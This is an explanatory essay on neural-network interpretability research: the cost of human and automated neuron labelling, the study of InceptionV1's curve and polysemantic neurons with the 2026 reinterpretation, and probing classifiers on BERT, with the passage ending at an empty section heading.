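The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5, and α controls how quickly p rises. Suppose the correct picture has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets, and the wrong one has 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.30 and −0.10. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.40, which is positive, so p is above 0.5. The average of p over 20 such trials is the unit's machine interpretability score. The team set α using 5% of the units that people had judged in 2023.

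The scores agreed closely with the human results, with a correlation of 0.98 for model averages and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data limited the correlation to about 0.82. As with the coherence score for topic models, the 0.98 figure comes from only a handful of models. But the team also used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then paid 236 participants to judge them. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

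The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that a human study of this size would cost over a billion dollars. The rate implied by their 2023 estimate for GoogLeNet would put it nearer $250 million, which would still be unaffordable.

The low price also let the researchers score one ResNet-50 after each of 100 training passes over the data. Interpretability rose sharply in the first pass and then declined. Having crowd workers rate a sample of 84 units after every pass would have cost about $40,000 at 2023 rates.

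The formula used to rank the 835 models also compares each test picture with the weakly activating references, so the same process of elimination that Colin and colleagues found in people can raise a model's score. A high correlation with the human scores does not rule this out, because the human scores have the same flaw.

Almost all of the 835 models came from timm, an open library of vision models, and the team included only models trained at least partly on ImageNet. Once they no longer needed human judgement, they studied over 90 times as many models, but their selection depended on what a standard library contained.

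### Checking a label for 72 cents

To check a unit's label, many crowd studies, including the one by Bau and colleagues, showed workers only the regions that activated the unit most. A unit that responds only to poodles would pass such a test with the label "dog", because every picture shows a dog. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept across the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Each picture of a spaniel would then lower the score for the label "dog", because the poodle unit does not respond to spaniels.

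The team paid 6 cents for a task with 15 pictures, or 0.4 cents per judgement. At that rate, having three raters check every picture would cost $600 per label.

Checking a random sample would be cheaper but works badly for rare concepts. If one picture in a thousand shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 pictures has a 91% chance of containing none. The team therefore used importance sampling, which means choosing informative pictures more often and correcting for it afterwards. A model called SigLIP, which matches pictures with text much as CLIP does, first guesses how likely each picture is to show the concept. The probability of choosing picture x is roughly:

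q(x) ∝ |a(x) × c(x)|

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation and c(x) is SigLIP's estimate, each measured as a distance from its average. The sample therefore contains many pictures that strongly activate the neuron and probably show a lizard. To avoid bias, the method weights each picture in inverse proportion to how much it raised that picture's chance of selection, so a picture that was 20 times as likely to be selected as under random choice gets one twentieth of the weight. The method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the pictures.

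The second saving came from how the team combined the raters' answers. A majority vote treats a surprising answer like any other. Bayesian pooling starts from a prior probability that the picture shows the concept, here SigLIP's guess, and updates it using the workers' error rate of about 13%:

posterior odds = prior odds × (0.87 / 0.13)^(yes votes − no votes)

Suppose SigLIP gives a picture a 1% chance of showing a lizard and both raters tick it. Their votes multiply the odds by about 45, which raises the probability to 31%. If SigLIP had given 50%, the same votes would raise it to 98%. Combining SigLIP's estimate with the votes in this way took about a fifth as many ratings to reach the same accuracy.

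Together the two steps produced the 150-fold saving. With 90 pictures and two raters for each pair of a neuron and a label, the whole study of 1,000 pairs cost $720. The reported cost of reaching the same accuracy with random samples and simpler pooling was $108,000. Having three raters check every picture for all 1,000 pairs would have cost $600,000.

Half of the 200 neurons came from a late layer of ResNet-50 and half from a late layer of ViT-B/16. Of the five labelling methods, Linear Explanations scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The other three, two of which use large language models, scored about 0.12. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it had to give one concept. The researchers think it scored highest because it fits the neuron's whole range of activations, while the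 other methods concentrate on the highest activations.

One reason for caution is that the winning method also learned from SigLIP, the model that guided the sampling and supplied the prior. The method still came first in both networks when the team used the same 1% prior for every picture, so the pooling probably didn't decide the result.

The budget also limited which methods the crowd could judge. The team first scored the available methods automatically and kept the best five. This eliminated Network Dissection and MILAN, which scored very low, particularly on the vision transformer. That comparison was somewhat unfair, because both methods are designed to use an activation map and the transformer's neurons gave only a single number per picture.

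Automatic labels could also cost about as much as paying people to check them. MAIA, one of the five methods, has a language model run its own experiments on a neuron. With GPT-4o, labeling 100 neurons cost the team about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for the vision transformer, or $0.65 to $1.16 per label.

### Label costs and standard networks

The price per unit varied widely between these studies, mostly because they asked people to do different things:

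| Study | Networks | Units or features | Approximate cost | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues, 2022 | 7 | 20,272 | $4,900 | 24 cents |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | 9 | 767 | at least $12,000 | at least $15 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | 200, with 5 labels each | $720 | $3.60 |
| Colin and colleagues, 2026 | 6 | about 6,000 | $1,300 | 22 cents |

The figure for 2026 is the $2.95 payment multiplied by about 440 participants. Colin and colleagues kept it low by testing many features a few times each, after a pilot showed that this gives a steadier average for a model than testing fewer features more often.

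The cost of labels determined how much of each network people judged. Zimmermann and colleagues say they could not afford to test every unit, and Oikarinen and colleagues also cite their budget. Cost also affected which questions researchers asked. Bau and colleagues could compare 24 networks because they asked only which concepts from an existing list had a matching unit. Asking what each unit responds to, without a list, would have required new descriptions for every network.

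There is much weaker evidence that cost determined which networks researchers chose. Network Dissection could label any convolutional network without further annotation, but Bau and colleagues still used the four familiar ones. These included ResNet-152, then one of the most accurate classifiers available, so the cost of labels was not restricting them to outdated models. The 2024 follow-up is stronger evidence against cost as the explanation. A year earlier, the same researchers had blamed cost for the small number of models they tested. Once scoring was automatic, they tested hundreds more, but took them from the same public supply of ImageNet classifiers. In 2026, Colin and colleagues spent about as much on six newer models as a few tests had cost in 2023. They kept five of the six at the same standard size to compare training methods fairly.

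The available tools explain some choices of model better than the cost of labels does. The usual method for generating artificial pictures that activate a unit was developed mainly on GoogLeNet, which other researchers inspected for years under the name InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the method's settings did not carry over to other models, so they had to write a new procedure to choose them for each unit. They left vision transformers out of that part of the study because they found no method they trusted for those models, and cheaper crowdworkers would not have changed that.

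Earlier spending on labels influenced some later choices of network, because existing human data made a network more useful to study again. When Zimmermann and colleagues validated their automatic score in 2024, they ran the new human test on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, for which they already had human results to compare. Colin and colleagues chose ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 from the nine models of 2023 for their control experiment, which was meant to re-examine those models' scores. Existing data influenced only these checks on the method, and the main comparisons in both papers went well beyond the networks that people had already judged.

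## InceptionV1: years of expert inspection of one network

Over several years, a small group of researchers, first at Google and then at OpenAI, examined the neurons of GoogLeNet (which they called InceptionV1) themselves instead of paying crowdworkers to do it. Two examples from this network helped persuade much of the field that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had published those examples wrote that they had misread both.

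### From DeepDream to the Circuits project

Google researchers built InceptionV1 in 2014. A year later, others at the company released DeepDream, code that altered pictures to exaggerate whatever a network detected in them, producing psychedelic images. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), the same line of research led to *Feature Visualization* (2017), which contains pictures of what individual neurons respond to. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) then mapped combinations of activations in InceptionV1.

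In 2018 Chris Olah began reading InceptionV1's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, to study how the network computes each neuron from earlier ones. The work grew into a collaboration at OpenAI called Circuits, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced it to the public in *Zoom In* (2020). They wrote that thousands of hours of studying individual neurons had convinced them that most were understandable. They also wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

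When explaining the project, the team noted that InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, which they considered a lot but manageable for a group. They started with the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers and sorted them into families, such as detectors for lines, fur or small circles. These layers were easier because they have fewer neurons and are only a few steps from the input. The team spent a few minutes on some neurons and wrote entire articles about others.

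### How an expert studies a neuron

The most thorough study covered ten neurons in the fifth layer, called 3b, that detect curves at different angles. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose curves partly to persuade sceptics. Most researchers accepted that some neurons detect simple edges, but many doubted that any detect more complex concepts. Curves are slightly more complex than edges, and a computer can easily draw them for experiments.

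The first tool is feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. In simplified form, it looks for the picture:

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on picture x, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural patterns, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The procedure adds things to the picture only to raise the activation, so the result shows what causes the neuron to respond. But *Feature Visualization* points out that the procedure usually produces one extreme example, so experts also use real photographs, which show the neuron's whole range.

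The artificial pictures for neuron 379 in layer 3b always showed curves. Many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might have called it a clock detector. To test whether it detected curves, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The groups separated cleanly by activation. After hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team then traced which earlier neurons had activated neuron 379 and found subtle curves that he had missed.

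At the rate that Oikarinen and colleagues later paid crowdworkers, 800 judgements would have cost about $3. The expert time went into devising the tests and building the software for them. The team drew thin artificial curves of every angle and radius, some of which activated the neuron 24 standard deviations above its average. They also rotated photographs and saw each neuron in the family become inactive as the next became active.

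The researchers also disagreed with some of Network Dissection's labels. Its closest match for neuron 372 in the same layer was a cat detector, but they thought the neuron detected whiskers pointing left.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

The tests above show when a neuron is active. To find out how the network computes it, the researchers looked at the weights connecting it to the previous layer. Each neuron in 3b adds up the activations of earlier neurons at nearby positions in the picture, multiplied by their weights:

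a = ReLU(Σ wᵢ,ₚ × hᵢ,ₚ + b)

Here hᵢ,ₚ is the activation of earlier neuron i at position p, wᵢ,ₚ is its weight, and b is a constant.

The previous layer contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from one of these detectors to a 3b neuron that detects curves at the same angle, and the positive weights formed a curve. The 3b neuron therefore responds when small pieces of curve appear at each point along a larger one. The weights from detectors for the opposite angle are negative along the same path.

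Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five positions along the curve, each matching detector has a weight of 0.3, each opposing one has a weight of −0.2, and b is −1. A curve facing the right way activates the matching detector at all five positions with a value of 2, so the total is 5 × 2 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 and the neuron is active. A straight line that matches at only one position gives 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. A curve facing the other way activates the opposing detectors instead and gives 5 × 2 × (−0.2) − 1 = −3. ReLU turns both negative totals into zero.

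The team then checked that later neurons used the curve detectors to detect things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand to implement the algorithm as they understood it. Its neurons responded to curves of different angles and radii much as InceptionV1's curve detectors did. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because a mistaken account of the algorithm would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

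It was also very slow. The team expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. If the work took 500 hours, or 50 per neuron, one person would need about 250 years to study all 10,000 neurons the same way. Looking at each for five minutes would take about five months. *Curve Detectors* reports that the basics of the curve neurons were clear at first glance, so most of the time went into confirming and deepening an account the researchers already had.

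### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons did not make sense at a glance. The best-known is neuron 55 in a much later layer, 4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common and decided that they did not, because feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic.

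Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight represents 25 possible connections.

A second example suggested why such neurons exist. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than feeding another car detector as the researchers had expected. They called this superposition. They proposed that the network uses fewer neurons by storing unrelated concepts in the same ones, and can still separate them later because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

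In a small invented example, four neurons can store six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. If cars activate neurons 1 and 3, a later neuron can detect them by adding the activations of 1 and 3 and subtracting those of 2 and 4. The result is 2 for a car and zero or less for each of the other five concepts. But if the concept stored in neurons 1 and 2 appears together with the one stored in 3 and 4, all four neurons are active and the same calculation gives zero for every concept. The scheme therefore works only when concepts seldom occur together. With more neurons, each neuron can store many more concepts on average, because the number of nearly independent patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

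Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemanticity. Another is that a seemingly polysemantic neuron responds to a single concept that people fail to recognise. If superposition is the right explanation, inspecting neurons one at a time will never work well, and researchers first have to separate the concepts. Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 that someone might "unfold" a network in this way.

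Sparse autoencoders, which have many features but only a few active at once, were the main attempt to do so. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the observations in *Zoom In* through a 2022 study of superposition in toy models to the first sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023.

Evidence from other models also contributed to this change. Other researchers had reported polysemantic neurons in image models as early as 2016. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list later findings from language models that also turned researchers away from studying neurons. For example, automated explanations of neurons often fitted poorly, and facts seemed to be spread across many neurons. The single circuit from InceptionV1 mattered because it appeared to show superposition in a real network.

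### The 2026 reinterpretation

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew both examples. He had co-written *Zoom In* and now worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first unfolding the network.

Cammarata says the car circuit was the only example of superposition that he and Olah published and the only one he ever saw. He knows of no second circuit of the right kind from anyone else. He also argues that the car circuit was never superposition, because for the car signal to be hidden among dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that particular combination, as in the four-neuron example, and he found none that did.

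*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao Yunyi, 2026), a Chinese account of Nick Cammarata's essay, describes the new interpretations of these neurons. The "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, which cars often do. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from fireboats, while round objects lower its activation.

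The earlier mistake came largely from feature visualisation. ImageNet contains many animals, and the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur as it maximised the activation. Cammarata's team adjusted the penalties so that the generated images activated the neuron more like real photographs do, and looked at what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it. For the dog neurons, AI agents also traced signals through the network and switched off connections.

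Unlike the old reading of the cat-and-car neuron, the new one predicts that V shapes with no cat or car in them will activate it. The flames and spray fit this prediction, but a few striking examples do not show how reliably it holds. Broad labels such as "V shape" are also risky, because a sufficiently broad label can cover almost any mixture.

Cammarata's other main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He trained a version with later design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He repeated this over a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds, but these neurons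 did not mix unrelated things.

In a harsher test, the team cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Gao reports that all ten were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, which about ten neurons had previously covered, each at a different angle.

If these results hold, they are good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the mess in InceptionV1, since shrinking the network should otherwise have made the mess worse. They are harder to reconcile with the crowd and automated tests in which the original GoogLeNet scored above newer designs. Those tests sampled units from the whole network and measured how predictable their activations were, so they may not have tested the same thing.

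Neurons in language models can take positive or negative values, and in the essay Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3, which is also open-weight. The 2023 projects that classed far fewer neurons as interpretable used older models and weaker tools.

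The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says it also changes with how weak activations are treated, and that nobody should take it as precise. He attributes much of the remainder to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was polysemantic.

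### Objections and further tests

The essay attracted a lot of attention. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in how people receive the essay's claims.

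*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes responses from three researchers who were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

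Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He agreed that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's objection can hold even if most neurons have clear labels. Knowing what each part responds to does not explain how hundreds of thousands of parts produce an answer, just as labeling a neuron "curve" did not explain the algorithm for detecting curves.

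In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements on another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

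Random text makes that test fairly easy, because even an overly broad label would probably pass. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have undone. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the figures on weak activations came from one model and ran a similar test on 23. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone tracing a single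 prediction in the largest model would have about twenty times as many to consider. The test did not measure whether neurons have one main job, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 90% estimate.

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron contributes the name "John" in two contexts that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons can appear to mix unrelated concepts more than they do.

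Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in its neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. Many autoencoders work on the residual stream, and these could still be useful if Linsefors is right about neurons.

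### What expert time explains

Expert time clearly limited how many networks the group compared, since a team that spends months on ten neurons cannot repeat the work in many networks. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNets, but they called their evidence that networks share features anecdotal because they had not put enough work into comparing networks.

Annotation cost is a weaker explanation for the choice of InceptionV1. The number of neurons mattered because the team wanted to examine all of them, which would have been unrealistic in a much larger network. But other well-known classifiers were available, and studying ten curve neurons takes about as long in any of them. The team's existing tools and experience probably mattered more. Olah and colleagues credit the early visualisation work of Alex Mordvintsev, one of DeepDream's creators, with starting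 the lines of research they still followed, and each new study added to what they knew about this network.

The design of the network also gave the group a reason to look at other networks. In 2020 they noticed that InceptionV1's first layer was messier than those of other models, and they suspected this was because it was trained before several techniques that help deep networks learn were available. Cammarata now gives a similar explanation for the last layers. Checking the last layer of a few newer networks would have taken far less time than the curve study and might have raised doubts years earlier, but the group's plan to explain one network completely gave them little reason to do this.

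The expert time required also does not explain well why researchers relied on a single superposition circuit. They could have looked for a second one in InceptionV1 without a new network or new software, and by early 2021 the project's public discussion channel had more than 600 members. If Cammarata is right, there may have been no second example to find. Researchers also had less reason to search once the toy models had shown that superposition was possible and autoencoders offered a way around it.

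More hours of inspection might not have corrected the cat-and-car example either. The team had asked in 2020 whether cats and cars had something in common, but their visualisations misled them, so they needed a better tool or someone to question the one they had.

This kind of inspection has since come to need less of researchers' time, because AI agents can run many of the experiments that once filled their days. Cammarata used agents to return to InceptionV1 and then to inspect some of the largest open-weight models. That fits the view that neuron-by-neuron work had stayed on small networks because it took so much expert time. But the large models had only recently become available to download, and his belief that their neurons were worth inspecting was also new.

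## BERT: questions taken from corpora that linguists had already annotated

The InceptionV1 group had to make its own judgements about every neuron it studied. Researchers studying the language model BERT in the same years needed almost no new annotation, because linguists had already labelled the grammar of millions of words for other purposes.

Google released BERT in 2018. It learned mainly by filling in missing words in English text, and it soon held the best results on many language benchmarks. The base version has 110 million parameters in 12 layers and represents each token as 768 numbers at every layer. The large version has about 340 million parameters in 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT.

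### How a probe works

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a label from another model's activations. They first choose a property, such as part of speech, and find text in which people have marked it.

The word "love" is a verb in "they love jazz" and a noun in "their love of jazz". To test whether BERT represents the difference, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through BERT-base, saves the 768 numbers for each word at one layer, say the sixth, and pairs them with the tag that a linguist gave the word. The simplest probe computes:

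p(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the list of 768 numbers, and A holds 768 weights for each tag. Multiplying h by A and adding the constants b gives one score per tag, which softmax converts to a probability. If "verb" scores 2.0, "noun" scores 0.5 and all other tags score very low, the probe gives "verb" a probability of about 82%. Training adjusts A and b to make the linguists' tags more probable but leaves BERT unchanged. With 45 tags, this probe has about 34,600 parameters.

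The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. High accuracy suggests that the sixth layer contains information about parts of speech that a simple formula can extract. But Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that an accuracy figure means little without a comparison. The researcher can, for example, run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, since even random activations carry a lot of information about the words.

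### The linguists' work

Many of the English labels came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus that a team at the University of Pennsylvania began in 1989. By late 1992 its annotators had tagged 4.9 million words by part of speech. They had also drawn parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence combine into phrases, for 2.9 million of those words. The texts included newswire stories, computer manuals and chapters by Mark Twain.

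Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, describe how they kept the work manageable by having software annotate the text first and people correct it. In an experiment with four annotators, all with graduate training in linguistics, correcting tags took 20 minutes per thousand words, while tagging by hand took 44. The annotators also disagreed on fewer words when correcting, 4.1% compared with 7.2%. After a month of practice, they could correct over 3,000 words an hour. Correcting syntactic trees took longer, and even after three or four months some annotators corrected only about 750 words an hour.

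At those two speeds, going through all the material once would take about 5,500 hours. That would cost about $80,000 at the $15 an hour that Hoyle and colleagues paid crowdworkers in 2021, or about $380,000 at the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid interpretability researchers. Neither figure includes writing the guidelines, training the annotators or building the software. DARPA, the US Air Force and the US Army helped pay for the project, which the team intended for work on parsing, speech recognition and linguistic theory.

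Labour costs also affected what the trees recorded. In "she put the book on the table", the verb requires the last phrase, while in "she read the book on the train" it is optional. Annotators found this distinction hard to make consistently. The team let them skip it in unclear cases because this raised their speed by 150 to 200 words an hour. Anyone who used these first trees to test whether a model makes the distinction would have had unreliable labels.

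Later projects added other labels and languages. *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) described a multilingual corpus built to a standard of 90% agreement between annotators. Besides parts of speech and trees, the corpus labels names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Universal Dependencies applies one scheme of grammatical relations, such as subject and object, to many languages.

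### What the probes found in BERT

Traditional language-processing systems analysed text in a series of steps, starting with parts of speech and ending with coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow a similar order. They tested the base and large versions of BERT on eight labelling tasks, five of them from OntoNotes.

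For each task they trained a series of probes. The first had access only to layer 0, which represents each word without its context, and each later probe had access to one more layer. The improvement from adding layer ℓ is:

Δ(ℓ) = score(ℓ) − score(ℓ − 1)

The average layer at which the probes solve a task, leaving out the examples that layer 0 already solves, is then:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

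Suppose a task's score is 80 at layer 0, 88 with layer 1 added, and 90 from layer 2 onwards. The improvements are 8 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2.

On average, part-of-speech information appeared earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference, in roughly the same order in both sizes of BERT. Individual sentences could differ. In one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a city, and changed this to an organisation, the team, only after labelling it as the object of "smoked". Many examples were also very easy, with 89% of the part-of-speech tags already correct at layer 0. Rogers and colleagues add that another study found part-of-speech information most accessible in the middle layers, but it used different tasks.

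Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees. In the kind of tree they used, links connect words directly, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. Their probe learns a matrix B that transforms BERT's activations so that squared distances match the distances in the tree:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

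*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post about the work, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away. Suppose B places "was" at (0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1.73). The squared distances then match the tree, with 1 between "was" and "chef", 4 between "was" and "store", and 3 between "chef" and "store".

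To recover a full tree, the researchers joined the words using the shortest total distance and counted how many links matched the linguists' tree:

| Activations or method | Links correct |
|---|---|
| Joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, a slightly older language model | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

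The labels came from the Treebank's annotated newspaper text. At the speed its annotators worked, tagging and parsing a million words would take about 1,700 hours, so few probing teams could have produced such a dataset for one short paper.

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) repeated the test in 11 languages, including Arabic, Finnish and Indonesian. They took labels from Universal Dependencies and used a 110-million-parameter version of BERT trained on 104 languages. The probe placed 76.8% of links correctly on average, 22 points above the better of two baselines for each language. When they trained it on ten languages and tested it on the eleventh, it still placed 70.4% correctly, which suggests that BERT represents syntax in similar ways across languages.

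### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe that sees enough labelled text can memorise that "dog" is a noun. It would then score well even if BERT represented each word's identity but nothing about grammar. To measure this memorisation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

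They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in the formula above | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change what researchers conclude about a model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it was more selective on the second, so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. The check was cheap because a computer can assign random tags without annotators.

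*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so context never matters. The paper proposed comparing how much information about the property the activations contain before and after a chosen function transforms them. Belinkov reports that later work found the two approaches almost equivalent. He also notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

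Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Belinkov describes experiments that removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and then measured how well it still predicted words. Removing properties that probes could easily decode did not always make the predictions much worse.

### Did existing labels decide the questions?

Belinkov writes that probing needs a property chosen in advance, which restricts researchers to existing annotated datasets, often in English. The standard tasks fit this description. The tasks that the BERT study reused came from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), which took them from the traditional steps of text analysis, where labelled datasets already existed.

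The clearest evidence that annotation shaped this research is in the choice of languages. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their 11 languages do not represent the world's languages well, and explain that they could use only languages that had a large Universal Dependencies dataset and were in BERT's training data. When labels for other languages became available, researchers could probe those too. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used the part-of-speech dataset MasakhaPOS and built a control task from it.

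Researchers who rely on inherited labels can also miss what a model does differently from linguists, much as Network Dissection could find only the concepts on its list. Rogers and colleagues describe a method that measures, without labels, how much one word affects BERT's prediction of another. It found some syntax, but the structure was not very similar to the linguists' annotations. Chi and colleagues also partly avoided the problem. Their probe learned only distances, but when they grouped the links between words by direction, the groups largely matched relations such as subject and object. They could then examine where the groups differed from the official categories.

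It is less clear whether the labels explain the interest in syntax itself. Rogers and colleagues found more studies of BERT's syntax than of its grasp of meaning, as one would expect if researchers chose questions they could answer with treebanks. But many of these researchers were computational linguists who would have cared about syntax anyway, and their field had built treebanks because of that same interest. Researchers also studied questions for which they had no labels. They tested BERT's knowledge of the world by having it complete sentences such as "Cats like to chase ___", and wrote their own sentences to test whether it understood negation.

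The absence of studies on goals or planning is even weaker evidence that annotation costs shaped the research. BERT fills gaps in text that someone else has written and does not carry out tasks over many steps, so few people in 2019 had reason to look for plans inside it, and free labels for planning would probably not have changed that.

### Why researchers chose BERT

The same labelled sentences work for a model of any size, so the cost of labels did not favour small models. Hewitt and Manning, and the 2019 pipeline study, each used both BERT-base and BERT-large without needing more annotation. Computing limits, however, could favour a smaller model. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) compared only the 110-million-parameter base versions of BERT and related models, citing limited resources.

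BERT's availability probably mattered at least as much. Google and the software company Hugging Face offered many versions of it for download, and it had become the standard model for comparisons. It was also among the best language models of its time, so existing labels and open weights let researchers study a model close to the state of the art within months of its release. But OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, which it announced in 2020 and which had 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as BERT-base. Outside researchers therefore could not read GPT-3's activations, even though they had all the treebanks they needed to probe it.

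### Probes in 2025 and 2026

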